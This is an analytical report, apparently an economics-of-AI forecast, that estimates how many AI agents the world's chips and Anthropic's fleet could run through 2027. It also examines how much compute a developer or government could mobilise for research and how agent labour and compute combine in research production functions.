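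Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. Much of the difference comes from memory. The model's 1.6 trillion weights take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 41 gigabytes per chip for caches. The GB300 rack has 276 gigabytes per chip left, nearly seven times as much, although each chip has only about twice the memory. The comparison also favours the GB300 because Nvidia submitted a tuned configuration for it, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself.

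The same test gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, but Artificial Analysis counts only the power that the chips draw. If a GB300 needs at least the 2,090 watts of IT power that Epoch assigns to a GB200, a megawatt of IT power supports at most 27,500 agents. Multiplying a data centre's IT power by the published figure would then give more than twice the true count.

SemiAnalysis's benchmark gives a similar number per chip. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300s, or 48 per chip. The chips' memory held about 43 million tokens of cache, an average of 112,000 per session. Eight B200s held about 22 million tokens and served 196 sessions. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200 but nearly twice as much room for caches, because the weights take up the same space on both. The B200s also fetched nearly 20% of their cached input from the servers' ordinary memory,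 which is slower. A server can therefore handle more sessions than its chips' memory can hold, especially when agents are waiting for a tool.

The agreement between 48 and 57.5 is partly luck. SemiAnalysis used longer sessions and applied a load of 384, whereas Artificial Analysis searched for the maximum load at a fixed speed. Both results are also for an open model, and outsiders cannot run the same test on Claude or GPT because they cannot install those models on their own chips.

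### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Adding up the world's serving capacity requires a capacity figure for every type of chip, including many that no benchmark covers. Li's Inference Performance Index provides one by calculating how many agent requests a chip could serve at once. The standard request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The calculation accounts for each chip's speed, memory, links to other chips and support for number formats with fewer bits.

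By this index, agent-serving capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit operations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent-serving capacity. By mid-2026, two groups of Blackwell chips supplied most of that capacity, with B300s and GB300s at about 47% and B200s and GB200s at another 26%. Google's TPUv7 supplied about 14%. Blackwell chips accounted for only half of the total 8-bit computing power, so each H100e of Blackwell could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as an H100e of other chips.

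Growth will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent-serving capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. In Li's index, the VR200, Nvidia's next generation, scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300, which scored eight times as high as the H200.

The GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, counts of agents based on the index should be halved, but the growth rate doesn't change. The shortfall may well be larger for older chips, in which case usable capacity has grown more than 4.6-fold. Quilici and colleagues found that Hoppers run Kimi K3 poorly, partly because nobody has tuned the software for them, and the other benchmark shows a 41-fold difference, far above the index's eightfold one.

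### How many agents the world's chips could run by the end of 2027

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) summarise Epoch's estimate of how many agents could run on the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. They started from projected HBM shipments because they consider HBM the bottleneck in making AI chips. They converted the shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run.

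The full study puts the number of agents running at once at 33 to 171 million, if they use today's most capable models. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex. Working nonstop, these agents would work as many hours per week as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

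With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with a frontier model. Artificial Analysis measured 57.5 agents per chip, and at that rate 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s. If Epoch's hardware figure is close to 33 million, Epoch expects only one to five frontier-model agents per chip. Those 33 million chips would equal about 83 million H100e. That total is plausible, since sales would add 105 million H100e in 2026 and 2027 if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

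Such a large difference between models is hard to check. Quilici and colleagues think Anthropic's largest models have about as many weights as Kimi K3, which has only 1.75 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If so, most of the difference must come from other features that developers keep secret, such as the number of weights used per token, the size of the cache or the speed of each agent. A developer could also assign routine work to a smaller model of its own, so the frontier-model count is too low for a mixed workforce.

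Other assumptions push the estimate up. It counts chips when manufacturers produce them, although Li and Bye acknowledge that data-centre construction could delay their use. It also assigns all the chips to agents, leaving none for training or other services.

Customers may not want that many agents either. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the compute earned revenue at current prices, developers would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would require only 4 to 8% of the compute. Epoch AI had earlier warned that demand could outgrow capacity, because tokens processed were growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. Falling prices could explain part of the disagreement, since they let customers use more tokens for the same money.

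### From the world total to Anthropic

For a single developer, the calculation is:

agents = world total × developer's share of chips × share of its chips used for inference

Anthropic had about 1.9 to 2.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it had reached about 40 million by then, so Anthropic's share was roughly 6%. This share already allows for deployment lag, because it compares chips that Anthropic was using with all chips sold.

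More than half of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, which suggests that customers get less than half. Research also involves inference, for instance when a model generates its own training data. A reasonable central guess is therefore that inference of all kinds uses 40% of the compute.

| Input | Central value | Assumed 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2027 | 75 million agents | 33–171 million |
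| Anthropic's share of chips | 6% | 4–9% |
| Share used for inference | 40% | 27–60% |
| Anthropic's agents, end of 2027 | 1.8 million | 0.7–4.9 million |

The central estimate of the world total is the geometric mean of the two ends of Epoch's range, and the other two intervals extend a factor of 1.5 in each direction. If the errors are independent, the product is accurate to within a factor of 2.7. Two-thirds of the squared error comes from the world total, so knowing how many agents each chip can run would help more than better data on Anthropic's chips.

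Comparing this with Anthropic's current use of agents requires an estimate for September 2026. If agent-serving capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, by the end of 2027 it will be about 4.4 times its September 2026 level, so Anthropic could have run about 400,000 agents then, with an interval at least as wide as 150,000 to 1.1 million. The true number may be in the lower half of that interval, because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. By Li's index, a fleet with no Blackwells would have little more than half the average capacity per H100e, which would reduce the 400,000 to about 220,000.

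### The agents Anthropic runs

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal research platform. That is about 7% of the number its inference chips could have run, using the central estimate, or 3% to 20% across the interval. Working around the clock, 30,000 agents work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, about 24 times Anthropic's staff.

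Part of the gap exists because Anthropic's figure covers one platform and leaves out agents on other internal systems and all agents working for customers. Customers probably use most of the inference capacity, and Anthropic would lose revenue if it moved that capacity to its own research. A company also needs spare capacity for busy hours, so its average number of agents has to stay below the maximum.

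Research agents also need compute for their experiments, so AI 2027 assigned only 6% of a company's chips to running the agents themselves. An agent that trains a small model to test an idea may use far more compute on the training than on its own reasoning.

The number of people available to supervise agents may be another limit. With 600 to 1,300 researchers, Anthropic had roughly 23 to 50 agents per researcher on this platform alone, too many for anyone to follow closely. Many were probably subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of its task. Quilici and colleagues found that coding sessions often launch several short-lived subagents at once. If Anthropic's count of 30,000 included subagents, the number of independent projects was much smaller. If it included only the main sessions, more than 30,000 model instances were at work.

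## Disagreement over how much compute could be redirected or acquired

Anthropic could have run many more research agents in September 2026 if it had taken chips away from its customers or rented more chips. People disagree about how much compute a developer could gain this way. Some think the fleet in use is the right measure, because customers, contracts and chip supply leave a developer little compute to redirect or acquire. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, called finding enough compute "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Others think a determined developer, or a government, could command several times as much. Leopold Aschenbrenner took this view in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, where he predicted that the American national security state would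 become heavily involved in AI around 2026 or 2027.

### Moving chips from customers to research

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute spending about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that research had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s. Moving all the serving chips to research would have roughly doubled research compute. But OpenAI's fleet was growing about fourfold a year, so six months of growth would have had the same effect while OpenAI kept serving its users.

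A developer can also concentrate the research compute it already has. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only 9.6% went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models, and falls to 12.2% if they are excluded.

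OpenAI could have enlarged its training runs by much less than the tenfold these shares suggest. If the final runs took place within three months, 9.6% of the year's research budget was already about 38% of the research compute available in those months. Using all of it would have made the runs only 2.6 times as large and left none for experiments to show whether they would work. The chips were also spread across different places, where it is much easier to run many small experiments than one large training run. AI 2027 estimated that OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024, and that the links between its data centres were probably too slow for a larger run.

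Anthropic's accounts show what it would cost to take chips away from customers. The company told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so at least some of its chips can change jobs. Tom's Hardware breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026:

| Use | Compute cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.38 billion | 27% |
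| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Anthropic could have given research up to 11% more compute by ending free access, with no immediate loss of revenue. Redirecting paying customers' compute as well would have raised the gain to 51%, but those customers brought in $16.3 billion. Even after saving all its marketing costs and partner fees, Anthropic would have given up about $13.2 billion to free compute that cost $2.38 billion. Renting more chips would have been cheaper unless they cost more than 5.5 times what Anthropic usually paid.

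OpenAI has not published accounts like these, but rental prices limit the loss it would accept to redirect the half of its compute that serves users. At the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026, renting 870,000 H100e for three months would cost $8.6 billion. If that many chips were available to rent, OpenAI would have no reason to accept a larger loss from cutting off its users. A developer is therefore likely to redirect its serving chips only if it has a deadline of days or weeks, or if there are not enough chips to rent.

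### Renting chips that others use

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch also concluded that these three plus Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory probably had less than half. Its later central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world total if chips take three months to install, but 51% if they take six, so the five had less than half only if installation was fairly quick.

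Most of the remaining compute was presumably already in use. Recommender systems, smaller developers, companies that run open models, and work on images, biology and robotics all use AI chips. A developer that wants these chips has to outbid the current users or wait for their contracts to end. The room for growth is also limited. In Epoch's example, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production.

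SpaceX's contracts show how quickly developers can rent chips, and at what price. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the capacity would build up over May and June at a reduced fee. An agreement with Google followed weeks later, and Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports a deadline of 30 September for delivering all the chips.

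Fortune (2026) reports roughly 325,000 chips for Anthropic and 110,000 for Google. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, equivalent to 276,000 H100s. If Anthropic's other 95,000 chips were GB200s, they added the equivalent of another 240,000 H100s.

| Customer | H100e | Monthly fee | Price per H100e-hour | Time from agreement to full delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 516,000 | $1.25 billion | $3.32 | About two months |
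| Google | About 280,000 | $920 million | $4.50 | About four months |

These prices are two to three times the $1.60 that OpenAI was apparently paying at the end of 2025. Google agreed to the higher price although it owned more AI compute than any other company, so owning a large fleet does not protect a developer from shortages. Delivery was fast because many of the chips were already running. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2 and described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". A developer cannot count on finding a supplier with half a million spare H100e whenever it needs more compute.

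Anthropic has since rented much more compute from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At $3.32 to $4.50 per H100e per hour, that would pay for 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. SpaceX would have provided roughly as much compute in about seven months as Anthropic had in its whole fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic cannot rely on the contracts for long, because either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after January and March 2027.

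Signing contracts for new data centres is much faster than building them. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers a series of agreements that began in October 2025. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) gives their combined capacity as 14.8 gigawatts, on top of 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic had reserved earlier. Yet The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expected to have only a little over 3.5 gigawatts available in 2026. Anthropic aims to double that in 2027.

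Contracts also limit how a developer can spend its money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of the $518 billion it plans to spend whether or not it used the chips. Such commitments secure a place in the queue for chips but make it expensive to switch to a better chip or a faster supplier.

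### Memory, packaging and power

A developer that pays more can get a larger share of the world's chips, but it can do little to increase the total within a year or two. AI 2027 identified two steps in chip production as the main limits. One is high-bandwidth memory, of which the Korean company SK Hynix makes about 60%. The other is advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor and which the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates. AI 2027 expected the capacity of both to double each year, but reduced this to 1.65-fold growth because newer chips are harder to make. It then added a 1.35-fold annual improvement in the chips themselves:

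1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.23-fold growth in compute a year

Processor production was not a limit, because AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, and chip designers could take more from phones and laptops. AI 2027 forecast that the capacity available to redirect would run short after 2027, when growth in the number of chips might slow to 1.25-fold a year.

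Costs since then suggest that memory has become a tighter limit than packaging. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending in 2025. Newer chips also carry more memory, so its rising share does not prove a shortage, but it does mean that a developer seeking to have more chips made is mostly competing for memory.

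Finished chips also need electricity and people to install them. Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power* (2026) puts worldwide orders for gas turbines at over 100 gigawatts and yearly production capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly avoided a similar wait by taking over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators that another company had placed about two years earlier. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* notes that Reuters could not verify the deal. If it is accurate, Anthropic paid about $2 billion per gigawatt to avoid a long wait, and some other buyer will have to wait instead.

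Anthropic has also lowered its standards for sites. The Indian Express reports that it will now consider data centres as small as 50 megawatts, about a tenth of the power it used at New Carlisle. In upstate New York, one of its builders had to compete with a new football stadium for electricians, and eventually brought them in from other regions at extra cost.

Finance could also become a limit. Epoch AI found that the five big American hyperscalers were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than the cash their operations generated. They can borrow the difference, but they cannot keep increasing their borrowing forever.

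### A national AI project

A government could take control of other users' chips rather than only outbid them. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US government project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. They assumed that the government would bring private compute into one project and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

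They reached this figure in two ways. In the first, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware that becomes 30% more cost-effective annually. That buys enough chips to perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. In the second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gave 27 million H100e. If those chips sustain 40% of their 8-bit peak:

27 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations

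Berg and Ho give 3 × 10²⁹ for this second method. That figure would require about 65% of peak, but their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ is reasonable.

Spending has since risen so much that the comparison with Apollo understates what private companies already spend. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equivalent to about 3% of American GDP. An Apollo-sized budget would increase that by only a quarter. According to thezvi, Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand, which would cover more than a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate.

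The government's main advantage would therefore be its power to combine fleets. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Their estimate of 27 million H100e now looks low for a project that took over all the compute in the United States. If the world's stock reaches 125 million H100e by the end of 2027 and the United States still has three-quarters of it, the country would have about 94 million.

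Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act to move the project to the front of the queue for generators and to requisition electricity from existing power plants. The Act allows the president to make companies fill government orders first, and the government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic.

Power is the weakest part of their estimate. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need only 7.4 gigawatts, or 274 watts each. Their inputs give this figure only if a chip working at 40% of its peak speed also draws 40% of its maximum power. AI data centres draw 60 to 80% of their maximum on average, and their owners have to build for the maximum. At the GB200's 1,211 H100e per megawatt, the same fleet would need about 22 gigawatts.

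The need for power matters most for a project at a single site, which Berg and Ho treated as the hardest case. They proposed expanding a planned site in Texas or Pennsylvania by requisitioning about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. For a 22-gigawatt project, the shares would be about 12% and 37%. Leaving the chips where they are would avoid this problem, because they already have power there, but the project would have to train one model across many distant data centres.

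Berg and Ho raise several objections to their own estimate. A government might start such a project only in a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of new chips. Developers also scale up training runs in steps, testing at each one, and money cannot shorten all of that work. The estimate also omits the rise in chip prices that heavy government buying would cause, and what companies would lose if the project took chips they were using to serve customers.

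### How AI 2027's forecast has fared

AI 2027 published its compute forecast in April 2025, so part of it can now be checked against later data. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. It also projected that the leading developer, modelled on OpenAI, would raise its share of that stock from 5–10% to 15–20%.

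AI 2027 and Epoch's data use the same name for slightly different units. AI 2027 multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so halving the length and doubling the speed gives the same result. This agrees with Epoch's 8-bit measure for the H100 and its successors, but a chip that works only in 16 bits counts for twice as much in AI 2027's unit as in Epoch's. This matters little because such chips are a small share of a stock that grows this fast. A more important difference is that AI 2027 built its total from chips produced, so it should be compared with chips sold rather than chips running.

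| | AI 2027's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 50 million, at 2.5-fold growth |
| Added by Google in 2025 | 2.2 million H100e | 3.6 million |
| Added by Meta in 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.5 million |
| Added by xAI in 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | 0.4 million |
| Leader's average fleet in 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
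| Leader's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |

The forecast's world total for compute was good and, if anything, too low, even though the forecast is often criticised as extreme. Its figures for individual companies were much less reliable. It overestimated the compute xAI would add by a factor of three and underestimated Google's additions by about 40%.

AI 2027's forecast of the leading developer's fleet has held up better than its forecast of costs. It forecast that the leader would average 4 million H100e in 2026. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, OpenAI's $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.6 million, but after the 30% rise in rental prices it would pay for only about 2.7 million. OpenAI is therefore on course to spend more than AI 2027 forecast and get less compute.

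AI 2027 forecast that the leading developer would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal plans are for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year. Twelve gigawatts of GB200s would be 14.5 million H100e, just below the forecast range. That would be about 12% of the 125 million H100e sold by then, but about 15% of those running, so whether the forecast of the leader's share proves right may depend on which total is used. OpenAI's plans may also be delayed.

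### Anthropic over three months and two years

Anthropic has published enough to estimate how much compute it could mobilise for research, including training, starting at the end of 2026. If it has 3.5 gigawatts by then, and its fleet is as efficient as Epoch estimated for 2025, it will have about 3.0 million H100e.

For a deadline three months later, the floor assumes that the fleet is no larger than the lowest estimate for the third quarter, 1.9 million H100e, and that Anthropic moves nothing. Research then has 66% of it, or about 1.3 million. The central estimate starts with 66% of 3.0 million, adds the 7% that provides free access, and assumes one more rental as large as the May agreement with SpaceX:

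2.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.7 million H100e

The ceiling assumes that newer, more efficient chips raise the fleet to 3.4 million H100e and that Anthropic stops serving customers altogether. It also assumes that Anthropic rents 5% of the world's running compute, or about 2 million H100e, for a total of 5.4 million. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, the rental would cost about $20 billion for the three months, which Anthropic has. Finding that many chips would be harder, since the two SpaceX agreements of mid-2026 came to only 0.8 million H100e.

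Over two years, new data centres matter more than redirected chips. The floor estimate assumes that Anthropic reaches 7 gigawatts, its 2027 target, one year late and that SpaceX takes back about 1.1 million H100e. Research would then have about 3.3 million H100e. In the central case, Anthropic meets the target and doubles its power again in 2028, to 14 gigawatts, slightly less than it has already contracted for. At the GB200's efficiency, the fleet would be about 17 million H100e, with 11 million for research.

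The upper limit assumes that chip sales keep the world's stock growing 2.5-fold a year and that Anthropic gets 20% of the roughly 250 million H100e running at the end of 2028. Using its whole share for research would give Anthropic 50 million H100e. These chips would need about 41 gigawatts and would cost over $400 billion a year, even if the hourly price per H100e fell from $1.60 as chips improved by 30% a year. That is about nine times Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace, and Anthropic would have to raise all of it elsewhere because it would have no compute left to serve customers.

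| Compute Anthropic could put into research | Within three months | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.3 million H100e | 3.3 million H100e |
| Central estimate | 2.7 million H100e | 11 million H100e |
| Ceiling | 5.4 million H100e | 50 million H100e |

Anthropic's fleet in use, 3.0 million H100e, is close to the central estimate of what it could mobilise within three months, so it is a good measure for a short deadline. It is far too low for a two-year deadline, even if Anthropic makes no special effort and its suppliers only deliver what it has ordered. People who expect a determined developer to mobilise several times its present compute are right over two years, but most of the increase would come from contracts already signed.

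Data on the share of compute that serves customers and on the price of short rentals would narrow the three-month range most. Anthropic's quarterly accounts should show the share if the company lists its stock. If a developer could rent another half a million H100e without pushing the price up, the market would have more spare capacity than the 2026 deals suggest. The two-year range depends on whether suppliers deliver on time. Satellite images of the contracted sites, SpaceX's reports of its capacity and the output of the memory makers would give early signs. The first test comes in early 2027, when Anthropic and SpaceX become free to cancel their agreements.

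## Disagreement over whether a model instance counts as a researcher

Some of the compute a developer mobilises will run agents that do research. In August 2026, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main research platform worked as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, while the company probably had 600 to 1,300 human researchers. Adding the two gives a research staff about a hundred times the size of the human one, but leaving the agents out ignores nearly all the hours worked. People who study AI progress disagree about whether it is a worse mistake to count the agents this way or to leave them out.

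### The case for adding instances

An instance works around the clock, and once a model has been trained, another copy needs only the compute to run it, whereas a new human researcher needs years of education. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) is sceptical about very large numbers of virtual researchers but accepts that they may be much easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the same weights and background material, and can share code and experiment logs without onboarding.

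Instances also already do a lot of research engineering. The figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the maximum score fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

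It makes sense to count a model instance that writes and debugs training code if the developer would otherwise hire an engineer to do that work.

### The case against

A researcher's job includes things that models still do badly. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes trials of an Anthropic model released in November 2026. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard that apparently had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. But the essay concludes that the model falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

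An AI model's weak spots matter more when a project needs every part to succeed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research this way, as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is the simplest version of this idea. If machines did half of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only twice as fast.

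Anthropic says it has run into this limit, because people have to review far more code than before. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 300,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 technical staff. An automatic monitor screens every action for safety, but people can check only a tiny part of the research itself.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of *N* equally good judges have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average of their judgements is as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

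*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If model instances' judgments have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand instances are equivalent to about ten independent judges, and so are a million. This limit matters for choosing which idea to pursue, but much less for writing code that a test can check.

Finally, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding instances to the staff does not provide any.

### How labour and compute combine

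Economists describe this dependence with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [*γ* × compute^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*) × labour^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *γ* is the weight on compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use *σ*% more compute per worker. When *σ* is 0, each worker needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra workers without that compute are useless. The inputs are complements when *σ* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes compute^*γ* × labour^(1−*γ*).

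The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed. Labour and compute have equal weights, and each is measured relative to its starting amount.

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | No limit |

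The elasticity hardly matters for a small increase in labour, but it matters a great deal for the increases that agents make possible. An elasticity just below 1 still allows large gains. At 0.8, unlimited labour could raise research effort 16-fold.

### Agents and experiments compete for chips

A chip that is running an agent cannot run that agent's experiment at the same time. Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for this by using separate terms for inference compute and research compute. Inference compute determines the number of AI workers, which the model adds to the human staff, and research compute is the formula's other input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise lists labour, experimental compute and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

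Suppose that a developer has 1,000 researchers and 1 million H100e for research, that each agent needs 2 H100e, and that five agents do the work of one researcher. The developer could use all the chips to run 500,000 agents or use them all for experiments, but an estimate that includes both in full counts every chip twice. The next table shows research effort for different splits between the two uses, again with equal weights.

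| Elasticity | No agents | 10% of chips run agents | 50% of chips run agents | Best share for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 15 | 99% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, giving half the chips to agents would increase research labour 51-fold but leave the developer slightly worse off than with no agents.

Counting the chips twice would overstate the best achievable result by about 20% at elasticities of 0.5 and 2, and by a factor of 2 at an elasticity of 1. Choosing the wrong elasticity would cause a larger error, but double counting is easy to avoid.

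### Estimates from laboratories' staff and compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If developers responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The results table gives 27 company-year observations, but the years listed for the four companies add up to 25.

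The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. In the second, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which take more compute as models grow. This version gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. With the larger of the two standard errors they report, the 90% interval is about 1.5 to 3.7 for the first version and anything below 0.6 for the second. The choice of version therefore matters far more than the statistical error. At 2.58, ten times the labour would raise research effort 4.6-fold, and at 0 it would add nothing.

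The data cannot show which version is right. The staff figures come from PitchBook, a business database, and include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and had to guess which chips each company used in a given year.

Research compute is the least reliable input, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had only one ratio, from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a ratio of research to training closer to nine to one, although the two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but a shift in the ratio over the decade would.

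The assumption weakens the second version more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Research compute then drops out of the calculation, and the estimate of −0.10 reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices, after allowing for the growth of training runs. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence that researchers cannot do without large experiments. But the first version also has a problem, because adding training compute changed its elasticity, which should not have happened if it was correctly specified. It is safest to calculate results for elasticities of both 0.5 and 2, and to distrust any forecast that holds for only one of them.

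Spending is better evidence of the weights. If a developer divides its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the capital share of research spending as a sign of automation. Anthropic's share can be roughly estimated from its spending on compute for training, research and internal use, which was at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. At $100,000 a month each, 1,300 researchers would have cost $0.78 billion over the same period, which makes compute's share 88%. Counting all 3,000 technical staff as researchers lowers the share to 77%.

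Equal weights on compute and labour therefore exaggerate the effect of extra labour. With a weight of 90% on compute, ten times the labour multiplies research effort by only 1.1 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 1.3 if it is 1, and by 1.5 if it is 2.

Anthropic's use of its chips is consistent with a heavy weight on compute. Based on the earlier estimate of its serving capacity, 30,000 agents would occupy about 70,000 H100e, or 4% of its research compute, with a range of roughly 2 to 12%. In the example above, with an elasticity of 1, the best share for agents falls from 50% when the weights are equal to 9% when compute has a weight of 90%. However, the low share could also mean that each agent is worth much less than a fifth of a researcher, or that the count misses many agents on other platforms.

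### Limits on parallel work

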